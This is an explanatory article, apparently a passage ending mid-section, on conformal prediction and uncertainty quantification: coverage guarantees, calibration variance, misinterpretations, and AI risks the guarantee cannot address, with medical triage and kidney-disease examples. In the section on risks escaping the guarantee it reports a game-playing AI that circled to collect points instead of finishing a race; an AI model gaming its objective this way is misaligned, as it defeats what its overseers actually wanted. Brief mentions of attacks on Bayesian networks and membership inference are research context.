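# Risks of data-driven AI that uncertainty quantification and distribution-free methods cannot address

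## What a distribution-free guarantee promises

Data-driven AI systems learn from examples. A developer fits a model to past cases with recorded answers, then uses it on new cases to predict, for example, the type of tissue in a microscope image, the air pressure at a point on a wing, or the urgency of a patient arriving at a hospital. All such models make mistakes, and a prediction alone does not show how likely it is to be wrong. Uncertainty quantification is the family of methods that attach a measure of doubt to a prediction, as a probability, an interval or a set of possible answers.

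Conformal prediction belongs to this family and, unusually, has a proven error rate. The proof assumes nothing about the model and very little about the data, so statisticians call the guarantee distribution-free. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published the earliest versions in 1998 and 1999, and the simpler "split" form that most people now use dates from 2002. In their survey *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) credit this guarantee with handling "calibration risk", but they list no conformal remedy for misaligned objectives or for threats to security and privacy. Whether that division is right depends on the exact terms of the guarantee.

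### Measures of doubt

Most classifiers report something that looks like a probability. Their last step, the softmax, turns the model's internal scores into positive numbers that add up to one, with one number for each possible answer. These numbers need not match how often the model is right. Among all the cases where a model reports 95%, it may be right only 70% of the time. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that a confident wrong answer may well go unquestioned, whereas reporting high uncertainty gives a human the chance to step in.

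Bayesian methods try to do better by keeping track of what the training data leave open. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over its weights $w$ (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and updates that distribution on the training data $D$. The prediction for a case $x$ then averages over all settings of the weights, each counted by its updated probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

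Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size, so practitioners approximate it. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the approximations that need little compute often differ substantially from the best reference calculations. With deep ensembles, a cruder method, the developer trains the same network several times from different random starting points and measures how much the copies disagree. The survey rates this as the gold standard for quality, although training several networks takes more compute.

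These methods rest on a distinction between two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise that more data of the same kind would not remove. For example, two patients may arrive with identical readings, but only one needs immediate care. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. If a model has seen only two patients with a rare condition, twenty more would improve its prediction. Ensembles offer a way to separate the two. If two copies of a network estimate the probability that a patient is urgent, and one gives 0.9 while the other gives 0.1, their average is 0.5, which has the maximum entropy of one bit. Each copy's own prediction has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits. The standard decomposition counts the 0.47 as aleatoric and the remaining 0.53, which comes from the disagreement, as epistemic. If both copies had given 0.5, the whole bit would count as aleatoric.

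The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is useful but rather shaky. If the classifier is also given a blood test result, part of what looked like noise becomes learnable, so Gillis and Trappenberg treat the split as a modelling convention that depends on the chosen features and model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the distinction itself. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to measure. *Position* (2025), which argues that methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, shows that when a model is too simple for its task, the noise estimate is too high because it includes the model's own error. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that training can destroy an ensemble's signal of epistemic uncertainty even when it rewards the right predictions.

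Users of conformal prediction don't need to settle this dispute. The procedure accepts any of these measures, good or bad, and corrects it using cases outside the model's training data.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose a hospital has a triage classifier that uses a patient's age, vital signs and complaint on arrival to assign a probability to each of three urgency levels: immediate, urgent and routine. The hospital has set aside 999 past patients, with the level that staff recorded for each, as a calibration set. It will tolerate an error rate of 10%, written $\alpha = 0.1$. The procedure has four steps.

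1. Train the classifier on other patients, then freeze it.
2. Score each calibration patient by how badly the classifier did. A common choice is one minus the probability that it gave to the recorded level, so a patient whose recorded level got 0.98 scores 0.02, and one whose recorded level got 0.10 scores 0.90.
3. Sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 patients, $k$ is 1,000 times 0.9, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. Say it comes out at 0.75.
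4. For a new patient, keep every level whose score would be at or below the threshold. Here that means every level with a probability of at least 0.25.

A patient with probabilities of 0.62 for urgent, 0.31 for immediate and 0.07 for routine gets the prediction set {immediate, urgent}. A patient with 0.94 for routine gets {routine}. The set tends to be larger when the probabilities are more evenly spread, so staff can use its size as a rough signal of how difficult the case is.

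When the answer is a number, such as a length of stay, the usual score is the distance between prediction and truth, and the set is an interval around the prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that the guarantee holds for any score, but the usefulness of the sets depends almost entirely on which score is chosen. If the scores were random noise, each set would be a random selection of answers, just large enough to include the right one 90% of the time. An even less informative procedure would list all three levels for nine in ten patients, chosen at random, and none for the rest. Staff would learn nothing from it, yet it has 90% coverage, meaning that its sets contain the recorded answer in 90% of cases.

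### Why it works

The guarantee says that the set for a new patient contains the recorded level with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Here $X_{n+1}$ is the classifier's input for the new patient, $Y_{n+1}$ is the recorded level and $C$ is the set. The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. By step 4, the set contains the recorded level exactly when the new patient's score, computed with that level, is no higher than the threshold. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the 999 calibration patients, the new score is equally likely to take any place from first to thousandth when all 1,000 scores are sorted. It is at or below the threshold, the 900th smallest calibration score, exactly when it takes one of the first 900 places, and the chance of that is 900 in 1,000. In general the chance is $k/(n+1)$, and the rounding in step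 3 makes this at least $1-\alpha$. Ties can only raise it. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$.

The extra one in $n+1$ is the new patient, and it matters most in small samples. With ten calibration cases, the 90th percentile of the scores is the ninth smallest, and using it as the threshold would give coverage of 9/11, or about 82%. The correct threshold is the tenth smallest, which gives 10/11, or about 91%. With eight cases or fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the threshold becomes infinite and every prediction set contains every possible answer.

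The words "equally likely" assume what statisticians call exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case in any way would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a finite list of patients, even though they are not independent, because each draw changes which patients remain. Exchangeability fails when the new patient comes from a different population, and coverage can then fall far below its target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) measured coverage of 0.22 to 0.25 against a target of 0.90 when kidney disease models were applied to patients from a different database.

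Freezing the model in step 1 protects the same assumption. If the classifier had trained on the calibration patients, their scores would be too low, and the new patient's score would tend to rank near the top. A team can easily make a subtler version of this mistake by trying two finished classifiers on the calibration set, keeping the one with the smaller error, and then computing the threshold on the same 999 patients. Angelopoulos and colleagues set it as an exercise to explain why the guarantee no longer holds. The calibration patients' data influenced the choice of classifier and the new patient's data did not, so the patients are no longer interchangeable.

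Counting misses also treats every error as equally serious, but in triage it is worse to leave out "immediate" for a patient who needed it than to leave out "routine". *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the guarantee from misses to any loss that has an upper limit $B$ and never rises as the set grows. The hospital might assign a loss of 1 to a missed "immediate", 0.4 to a missed "urgent" and 0.1 to a missed "routine". It then loosens the cut-off on the probabilities until the average loss on the calibration set falls to $\alpha - (B-\alpha)/n$, which is 0.0991 for $\alpha = 0.1$, $B = 1$ and 999 patients. The expected loss for a new patient is then at most 0.1. Angelopoulos and Bates use the same method to limit the share of tumour pixels that an image model misses. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. The condition that the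 loss never rises as the set grows is essential, since *Conformal Risk Control* constructs losses that break it and whose expected value comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. One common loss that breaks the condition is the share of wrong answers in a set, which can rise when the set grows. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) recovers a guarantee for such losses if the procedure is stable, which roughly means that one more calibration case hardly changes the resulting loss.

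### One calibration, many patients

The probability in the guarantee is over two random draws, the new patient and the calibration set. It describes a hospital that draws 999 calibration patients, computes a threshold, applies it to one new patient, and then repeats the whole process with freshly drawn patients. Over many such rounds, 90% of the prediction sets contain the recorded level. Real hospitals calibrate once and use the same threshold for months. Their coverage over those months depends on which 999 patients were in the calibration set, and the guarantee covers only the average over all the calibration sets they might have drawn.

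Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured how much this matters using a classifier trained on 10,000 image patches of colon tissue to recognise nine tissue types. They split part of the remaining images into many small calibration sets, calibrated the classifier separately on each, and checked the coverage of every resulting predictor on a further set of images. Average coverage across the calibration sets was above the 90% target, as expected from the theory. But with only ten images per calibration set, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, and a clinic using one of them would have had no sign that its coverage was low.

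A short calculation gives almost the same figure. With ten cases, the threshold is the largest score. Coverage falls below 85% only if all ten scores are within the lowest 85% of scores in the population, which has a probability of $0.85^{10}$, or about 0.197. This calculation doesn't depend on the tissue or the classifier, so any model whose scores have no ties would show the same spread.

The general rule follows from the same idea. If we replace each score with its percentile in the population, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage of a calibrated predictor is then the $k$-th smallest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. This is Beta(10, 1) for ten cases and Beta(900, 100) for the triage classifier. The result requires all cases to be independent draws from one population, a slightly stronger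 assumption than exchangeability. The table applies this rule, with a target of 90%, to the three calibration sizes that Kladny and colleagues plotted and to the triage example.

| Calibration cases | Rank of the threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 50 | 46th | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
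| 200 | 181st | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 999 | 900th | 90.0% | 0.95 points | below 0.001% |

So the triage hospital can expect coverage between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates give the same range and conclude that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. Even with that many, just under half of all calibrations give coverage below 90%, though not by much.

Kladny and colleagues write that guarantees for a single calibration become meaningful only with very large calibration sets, which are often unavailable in medicine. That seems too strong as a general statement, since a busy emergency department sees a thousand patients within days, but it fits rare diseases and any attempt to calibrate separately for a small part of the population. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025)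 describes the same problem in aircraft design. Designers replace slow simulations with fast learned models and want an error estimate for each region of the aircraft, but they have little simulation data for some regions.

Both groups want a guarantee about the one predictor in use, and they can get one. The hospital chooses a second number, $\delta$, which is the risk it will accept of drawing an unlucky calibration set. It then moves the threshold to a higher rank until the Beta distribution puts no more than $\delta$ of its probability below the target coverage. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) gives this as a selection rule, with a variant for coverage over a fixed number of future cases. For the triage classifier, 95% confidence of reaching 90% coverage requires roughly the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th. The only drawback is that the sets get a little larger. With ten calibration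 cases, no rank is high enough, because even the largest score leaves a 35% chance of falling short. The hospital would need at least 29 cases, the smallest $n$ for which $0.9^n$ is below 0.05. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues build a guarantee of this kind for small samples and show that it approaches the standard one as the calibration set grows.

Since the remedy is this easy, the problem is mostly how people cite the theory. The guarantee is "valid for any sample size" only on average over calibration sets, so it doesn't justify calibrating on ten patients. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) distinguishes the mean of the coverage, which the usual guarantee controls, from the lower tail of the Beta distribution, which determines how often a bad calibration occurs.

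### What 90% does not mean

The 90% in a 90% prediction set describes how often such sets are right across the whole stream of patients. The most tempting misreading is to take it as the probability that the set is right for the patient in front of the doctor. Jessica Hullman lists this error first in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, a blog post that collects common errors from medical papers. Her example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that starts from the observation that every patient is unique and then offers conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". The set is computed from the individual patient's readings, but the 90% is not specific to that patient.

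Prediction sets can meet their overall coverage target and still fall short for some patients. Suppose that 70% of the triage hospital's patients get a set with a single level, and that these sets are right 87% of the time. The other 30% get sets with two or three levels, which are right 97% of the time. Overall coverage is the promised 90%, but a nurse who takes a single-level set as settled will be wrong for 13% of those patients, and a single level invites quick action. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend measuring coverage separately by set size. Coverage can also vary with the difficulty of the case. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) points out that sets can reach 90% by succeeding only on straightforward cases, and so fail clinicians in the cases where they most need a measure of doubt. Coverage can vary by diagnosis too.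 In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), skin-lesion sets met their overall target but covered melanoma too rarely.

Without further assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every patient. Suppose that patients' readings are so fine-grained that no exact description ever recurs. Pick any description $x$ and any answer $y$, and imagine a second population, identical to the first except that a minute fraction of its patients are exact copies of the pair $(x, y)$. In the second population, practically everyone with description $x$ has answer $y$, so a method that guarantees 90% coverage for every description must include $y$ in the set for $x$ at least 90% of the time. But if the fraction is small enough, a calibration set from the second population will almost never contain one of the copies. It will look just like a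 calibration set from the first, so the method must behave the same way in both. Since $x$ and $y$ were arbitrary, the method must include every possible answer for every patient at least 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this in full and show that, for numerical predictions, the intervals therefore have infinite expected length. Weaker guarantees are still possible, such as coverage within each of a few large groups, and Hullman considers it a misconception to dismiss all conformal methods because the simplest version lacks such guarantees.

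A less serious mistake is to read too much into a short run of results. A hospital with true coverage of 90% and 50 arrivals a day will average five misses a day. On most days the count will fall between about two and nine by chance alone, so a day with eight misses is little evidence that the threshold has gone wrong.

In split conformal prediction, the score measures how poorly a candidate answer fits a patient, according to the model. Hullman also finds papers that describe it instead as a measure of how unusual a new patient is. But a patient unlike anyone in the training data can still get a confident prediction, and therefore a low score for one answer and a small prediction set.

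The prediction set {immediate, urgent} also does not show which level is more likely. If a blood test comes back an hour later, staff have no rule for updating the set with the result, as they would for a probability. The hospital would need a classifier that reads blood tests and a new threshold calibrated for it. Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, prove several versions of this gap between coverage and belief. They advise using conformal sets as a guardrail at the last stage of a decision process, with an ordinary probability model underneath that can be updated with later evidence.

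## Which AI risks the guarantee does not speak about

In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao examine which AI risks conformal prediction can reduce. Both research the method, and they wrote the essay for a volume in honour of Gammerman, one of its inventors, so they had reason to be generous to it. Yet their summary table lists no conformal remedy for three risks and omits a whole category of risks.

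### Seven categories of risk

The first risk on the list is poor performance, which has three parts. Calibration risk arises when a model's uncertainty estimates do not match its actual error rate. Generalisation risk arises when the model is used on data that differ from the data it was built on, and robustness risk arises when a single case is unlike anything in the training data.

Bias comes in two forms. A model can make slanted predictions about a group, as Amazon's recruitment model did when it marked down applications that mentioned a women's chess club. It can also make more mistakes for one group than for another. An audit of commercial face recognition systems found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and up to 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

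Human–AI interaction includes trusting a system too much or too little, as well as deliberate misuse, such as fraud with faked video. Objective misalignment means that the formula a system optimises differs from what people want. Security and privacy covers using private data without consent and reconstructing confidential data from a model's output. Under ethics, law and accountability, the essay includes the question of whether anyone should use AI to decide on parole. The last category, broad social consequences, ranges from lost jobs and energy use to AI that surpasses human intelligence.

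| Risk | Conformal remedy that Bellotti and Zhao list |
|---|---|
| Calibration | The coverage guarantee |
| Generalisation | Tests that warn when the data change |
| Robustness | Scores that flag unusual cases |
| Biased predictions | None |
| Biased performance | Calibration by group, exact or approximate |
| Human–AI interaction | Reliable prediction sets |
| Objective misalignment | None |
| Security and privacy | None |
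| Ethics, law and accountability | Uncertainty measures for reporting |

By "None", Bellotti and Zhao mean only that the method does not obviously address the risk, not that it cannot, and they look for remedies elsewhere. For biased predictions, they suggest revisiting data collection and pre-processing, or fitting a second model to the first one's errors. For misalignment, they recommend more validation and better task specification, with help from software engineering. Security and privacy risks also have technical solutions, which they consider part of computer security. Their table has no row for broad social consequences, and they propose no remedy for them.

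Some filled rows cover only part of their category. Reliable prediction sets may help a nurse avoid trusting the classifier too much, but they do not stop a fraudster. Similarly, a parole board can publish its model's error rate without having decided whether to use a model at all.

### What the method contributes

The essay's case for conformal prediction is strongest on calibration. It cites an experiment on estimating bone age from medical images, in which the coverage of conformal intervals stayed close to the chosen level. The coverage of QD-Soft, a rival method that trains a network to produce intervals directly, was sometimes far above that level and sometimes far below it.

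A coverage shortfall can warn of drift. If the cases are exchangeable, coverage must hold, so a shortfall too large for chance means that they are not exchangeable. Conformal testing checks for this continuously. Each new case gets a p-value, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high as its own. If ties are broken at random, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 as long as the cases are exchangeable. The test is a series of imaginary bets that the values are uneven, one per case, starting with a stake of 1 and never risking more than is left. While the cases are exchangeable, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. A triage hospital that sees the stake pass 100 therefore has good evidence that something about its patients or records has changed.

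Bellotti and Zhao suggest using such tests to decide when to rebuild a model, or to check whether reweighting old data has made it resemble the new data. But computing the p-values requires recorded outcomes, which may take years in credit scoring. An alarm also does not correct the prediction sets that staff have already used.

Their argument about unusual inputs is weaker. They give the example of Teslas on autopilot, which had 11 accidents with stationary emergency vehicles between 2018 and 2021, a situation their training data had not prepared them for. They expect such a case to produce a large prediction set, which the system could treat as a warning. But an ordinary classifier's scores may give no such warning, because the classifier can still make confident predictions about unfamiliar cases. Purpose-built scores do better, as in a study the essay cites by Laxhammar and Falkman, who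 scored ship movements by their distance from the most similar known ones and found abnormal routes with few false alarms.

Regulators also want the calibrated uncertainty outputs that the method provides. Kladny and colleagues note that FUTURE-AI, a consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, requires them as part of a system's traceability. They also warn that uncritical reliance on the theory can create an unjustified sense of safety. The danger grows if a reader takes a certificate for one property as a certificate for the whole system. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Trustworthy AI* that a failure at any stage, from data preparation to monitoring, can undermine trust in everything else. Improving one property can also damage another, for example when privacy rules limit how fully a system can explain its output.

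### Reading the guarantee term by term

The terms of the coverage statement show why some rows are empty:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

$P$ is the probability over a random draw of calibration cases and a new case, all interchangeable, so it does not cover a patient from a different population or an input someone designed to fool the model.

$Y_{n+1}$ is the recorded answer. In triage, this is the level staff wrote down, which may not be the level the patient needed. If a company calibrated a recruitment model on its past hiring decisions, 90% of the prediction sets would contain the decision the company would have made, and that decision could reflect the company's prejudices.

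The symbol $\in$ means only that the outcome falls inside the interval, so the guarantee does not show whether predictions tend to be too high or too low. Suppose a model underestimates women's hospital stays by a day on average, and calibration gives every patient an interval of three days on either side of the prediction. The intervals may well contain 90% of recorded stays. But women's intervals are still centred on predictions that tend to be too low, so a manager who plans beds by the midpoint will keep underestimating. Calibrating separately for women would change the width of their intervals but not the centre. This is why the table lists a conformal remedy for biased performance but none for biased predictions.

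$C(X_{n+1})$ is a set of answers for one patient. The statement does not restrict how the hospital obtained its data or what the procedure reveals about the people in that data. For instance, the threshold in the triage example is the score of one real patient, the 900th in order. The statement also does not cover what staff do with the set. Finally, the hospital chooses $\alpha$, and no calibration can show whether one miss in ten is acceptable in an emergency department.

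### Three ways a risk escapes

Risks escape the guarantee in three ways:

- **The assumption fails, so the promise is void.** The hospital calibrates on adults and then opens a children's ward.
- **The promise holds but concerns the wrong quantity.** The sets contain the recorded level, but staff recorded too low a level for patients who rarely complain.
- **The harm is not a prediction error, so no error rate describes it.** The hospital trained its classifier on records that it had no right to use.

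The difference matters in practice, because a hospital that checks its coverage will see something different each time.

When the assumption fails, coverage usually moves away from its target. The hospital can notice this if it collects recorded answers for the new patients, but not by checking the old population. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, four of the five kidney disease models that failed on a different database had met the 90% target on test patients from their original one. Datta and colleagues point out that performance can change even if the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Suppose coverage is 95% for younger patients and 85% for older ones, with equal numbers of each. If older patients later make up 80% of arrivals, coverage drops from 90% to 87%, even though neither group has changed.

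Coverage can stay at exactly 90% and still give false reassurance if the guarantee is about the wrong quantity. Bellotti and Zhao describe an experiment in which an AI system learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. The boat went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A conformal predictor for the game score could have had perfect coverage throughout. To discover the problem, someone has to measure another quantity, such as whether the boat finishes. Once someone has measured that quantity for a sample of cases, conformal prediction can be used to predict it, and the guarantee then applies to something people care about. Similarly, a hospital that records group membership can measure a shortfall in a group's coverage and calibrate for it, as Bellotti and Zhao did in their experiments.

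Choosing a better answer to predict does not help when the harm is not a prediction error. Conformal risk control lets the hospital control a loss other than misses, but the hospital must be able to calculate that loss from one patient's prediction set and recorded answer. A privacy leak cannot be calculated this way, because it depends on how the system's output would differ if one person's record were missing from the data, which means comparing two runs of the whole procedure.

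For two of the three empty rows, biased predictions and objective misalignment, the main problem is that the guarantee measures the wrong quantity. The third, security and privacy, includes both data leaks, which are not prediction errors, and attacks that alter inputs or calibration data, which break the exchangeability assumption. Researchers do warn users about some of these limits. For example, *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) mentions subgroup coverage and distribution shift. But these warnings are about prediction sets that miss the correct answer too often, so they would not alert users to harms that occur even when coverage holds.

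### Bayesian methods and ensembles have the same gaps

Switching to another kind of uncertainty quantification does not close any of the three gaps. Bayesian models and ensembles usually have no proven error rate, and their estimates also get worse when the data change. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble classified ordinary test photographs with 95% accuracy, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. On heavily corrupted versions of the photographs, accuracy fell to 58% and the difference grew to about 21 points. The ensemble still had the best calibration of the methods tested.

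More accurate Bayesian calculations may not help when the data distribution shifts. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) calls it unsettled whether approximate Bayesian averaging systematically improves reliability under shift, and cites evidence that a more accurate approximation does not necessarily make a model more robust. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, got substantially better estimates with a prior that adapts to the new inputs and raises uncertainty far from the training data. Their method learns what a shift looks like from small resamples of the original dataset, so it relies on real shifts resembling the ones in those resamples.

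Bayesian neural networks are also vulnerable to deliberate attacks, although some researchers had claimed that they are inherently resistant. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) shows that relatively unsophisticated attacks succeed even against networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that serves as the reference standard. It also identifies errors in the earlier work.

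An ensemble can be just as wrong about the quantity that matters. If staff consistently record too low a level for some patients, every copy of the network learns the same mistake, and the agreement between copies looks like certainty. *Position* demonstrates a related failure in a deep ensemble whose copies all missed the same part of a curve and disagreed little there, although their predictions were clearly wrong. The paper recommends treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for systematic error separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Conformal prediction has an advantage here because it calibrates on the model's actual errors, so a shared mistake raises the scores. But if the mistake is in the labels, the calibration set contains it too.

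A Bayesian model may be worse for privacy than an ordinary one. *Who's Afraid of Thomas Bayes?* (2021) tested membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular record was in the training data, and found Bayesian models about 10% more vulnerable than ordinary ones.

### Can later work fill the empty rows?

Bellotti and Zhao suggest that future research might extend conformal prediction to the risks their table leaves open. For security and privacy, this work had begun before they wrote. Cherubin's *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (2026) lists conformal defences against network intrusion, malware, manipulated inputs and poisoned data, along with early work on privacy. There are now private variants, such as *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search* (2025), and attack-resistant ones, such as *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction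 via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025). So the table's empty row understates what the method can do, although the protections these variants add come from computer security and privacy research, not from the coverage guarantee.

Cherubin's own contribution is to use conformal prediction for attacks. An attacker trying to guess a secret gets a short list of candidates that contains the secret at a rate the attacker chooses, with the same guarantee a hospital would get.

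Progress on biased predictions and misaligned objectives depends on whether someone can record the answer people actually want for at least a sample of cases. Broad social consequences look much harder to address. A rise in unemployment, for example, is not an answer that a model gets right or wrong in an individual case, so there is nothing to put in a calibration set.

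## Data drawn from the wrong people, places or times

The people who collect cases to calibrate a hospital's model determine which patients its coverage guarantee applies to. Bellotti and Zhao write that many AI risks start as problems in the data, and they cite *Dark Data*, a 2020 book by the statistician David Hand. Hand uses "dark data" to mean any data that people lack, including data they do not know they lack.

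The book sorts dark data into fifteen types, and Meng (2019) lists them all in a column about the book. The seven types in the table can make calibration cases differ from the cases a model is used on. Several of the other eight concern values that are present but wrong, such as measurement errors and fabricated records.

| Hand's type | Example |
|---|---|
| Data we know are missing (1) | A triage record has no urgency level |
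| Data we don't know are missing (2) | Patients leave the waiting room before anyone registers them |
| Choosing just some cases (3) | A hospital calibrates only on weekday arrivals |
| Self-selection (4) | People decide for themselves whether to seek care |
| Data which might have been (6) | Nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan |
| Changes with time (7) | A new scanner produces different images |
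| Extrapolating beyond your data (15) | A hospital uses a model built on adults for children |

### How cases get into the data

More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. In *Dark Data. Bright Light*, Hand recalls a consultancy project that aimed to use many millions of financial transactions to work out which customers should get a loan. A bank knows who defaulted only among the people it lent to, and it presumably chose them because they looked like low risks. A model built on those customers could be seriously misleading about future applicants. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of consumer credit, compares this to bail and hiring. A court learns how a defendant behaves on bail only if the judge grants it, and an employer never sees the work of someone it turned away.

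People also select themselves into or out of a dataset. Hand (2020), in *10-Minute Talks*, describes how this distorted COVID-19 data. People decided whether to contact health services, and many who had the disease had no symptoms, so many cases were missed. Even an exact count of deaths could then give a death rate that was too high. With 100 deaths among 5,000 known cases, the rate looks like 2%, but if 20,000 people had the disease, it is 0.5%.

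Data can also become unrepresentative over time. Bellotti and Zhao mention that CT images change as scanners improve, and that doctors may change their behaviour in response to automation. In the second case, the model helps cause the shift that makes it less reliable.

The harm from missing data depends on why the data are missing, and *Dark Data* distinguishes three mechanisms. If a clerk loses a tenth of the files at random, the remaining patients are still exchangeable with new ones, and the guarantee still holds with a smaller calibration set. If the hospital keeps fewer records of older patients, the gap depends on age, which the hospital knows and can correct for. Gaps are hardest to correct when they depend on the missing value itself, as when people with a high body mass index decline to give it. Loan outcomes may well have gaps of this kind. If a loan officer rejects applicants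 who seem evasive but doesn't note this in the file, a rejected applicant is a worse risk than an accepted one with an identical file.

### How far coverage can fall

Let $P$ be the distribution of the calibration cases and $Q$ the distribution of the cases in use. For a new case from $Q$, coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q).$$

The last term is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. After calibration the threshold is fixed, so "the set contains the recorded level" is one such event, and its probability cannot drop by more than this distance.

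Suppose the triage hospital's prediction sets cover 98% of patients who walk in and 58% of those who come by ambulance. If 80% of patients walk in, overall coverage is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58%, or 90%, which meets the target. Then a neighbouring emergency department closes, and ambulance patients become 60% of arrivals. Coverage falls to 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 58%, or 74%.

The distance between the two mixtures is 0.4, the change in the share of walk-ins, so the bound guarantees only 50% coverage. It assumes the worst case, in which the shift removes only patients whose sets were right and adds only patients whose sets are wrong. Real shifts often reduce coverage by less. In *C-GRPO* (2026), the coverage of a language model calibrated on school mathematics problems stayed well above the bound even on graduate-level science questions.

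In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested what happens when whole groups are missing from the calibration data. They studied systems that answer only when they are confident enough, with a certificate that the error rate among the answered cases stays within a set limit. By design, the certificate may fail in up to 10% of calibrations. The simulation had six groups of varying difficulty. With all six in both the calibration and the test data, the error rate exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the error rate exceeded the limit in 9% to 30% of trials.

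The hardest groups caused most of the failures. Zhou and Wang calibrated a detector of AI-generated images on images from four generators and tested it on images from three others. At one error limit, the certificate failed every time the test set included all three of the hardest generators, and never when it included one or none of them. A stricter threshold, set by the hardest group in the calibration data, mostly fixed the simulated failures, but in one setting it cut the share of cases that the system answered from 62% to 2%.

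A hospital cannot use the bound as a certificate, because it does not know the distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes estimating this distance as impractical without the densities of both distributions. The bound is more useful for working out afterwards what went wrong.

### Kidney disease models in a second hospital

Michael Eniolade's kidney disease study, *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, is an example. The May 2026 version used 400 patient records from a hospital in Vellore, India, and 62.5% of these patients had chronic kidney disease. Eniolade trained five classifiers on 279 patients, calibrated them on 60 and tested them on 61. Every classifier ranked all the test patients with the disease above all those without it.

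Eniolade then applied the same classifiers to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, 23 of whom had the disease. Coverage for these patients fell to between 21% and 25%, and the ranking was little better than chance.

The share of patients with the disease was 39 percentage points lower in Boston than in Vellore. The bound limits the loss of coverage from that change alone to 39 points. Coverage fell by 57 to 76 points, so the classifiers' inputs must also have differed between patients with the same diagnosis at the two sites. One reason is that the Boston data lacked seven of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled with typical values from Vellore. The definition of the disease also differed, because the Vellore records carried a diagnosis, whereas Eniolade labelled the Boston patients by a cut-off on estimated kidney function.

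One classifier, a logistic regression, gave every Boston patient a single answer and was right for 23.7% of them. The same percentage of patients had the disease, so a model that called everyone diseased would have been equally accurate.

With only 97 patients, chance could move a measured coverage of 22% by about eight points either way, which is far too little to explain the fall. Generalising from this cohort is a bigger problem. It is small and comes from a public demonstration dataset, and much of the input is filled in, so it cannot show how much coverage a real hospital would lose. Eniolade calls the evaluation a stress test, not a formal external validation.

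### The same questions under different settings

Anything that changes the scores can break the guarantee, even if the cases stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) demonstrated this in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, using eight small language models and four sets of multiple-choice questions.

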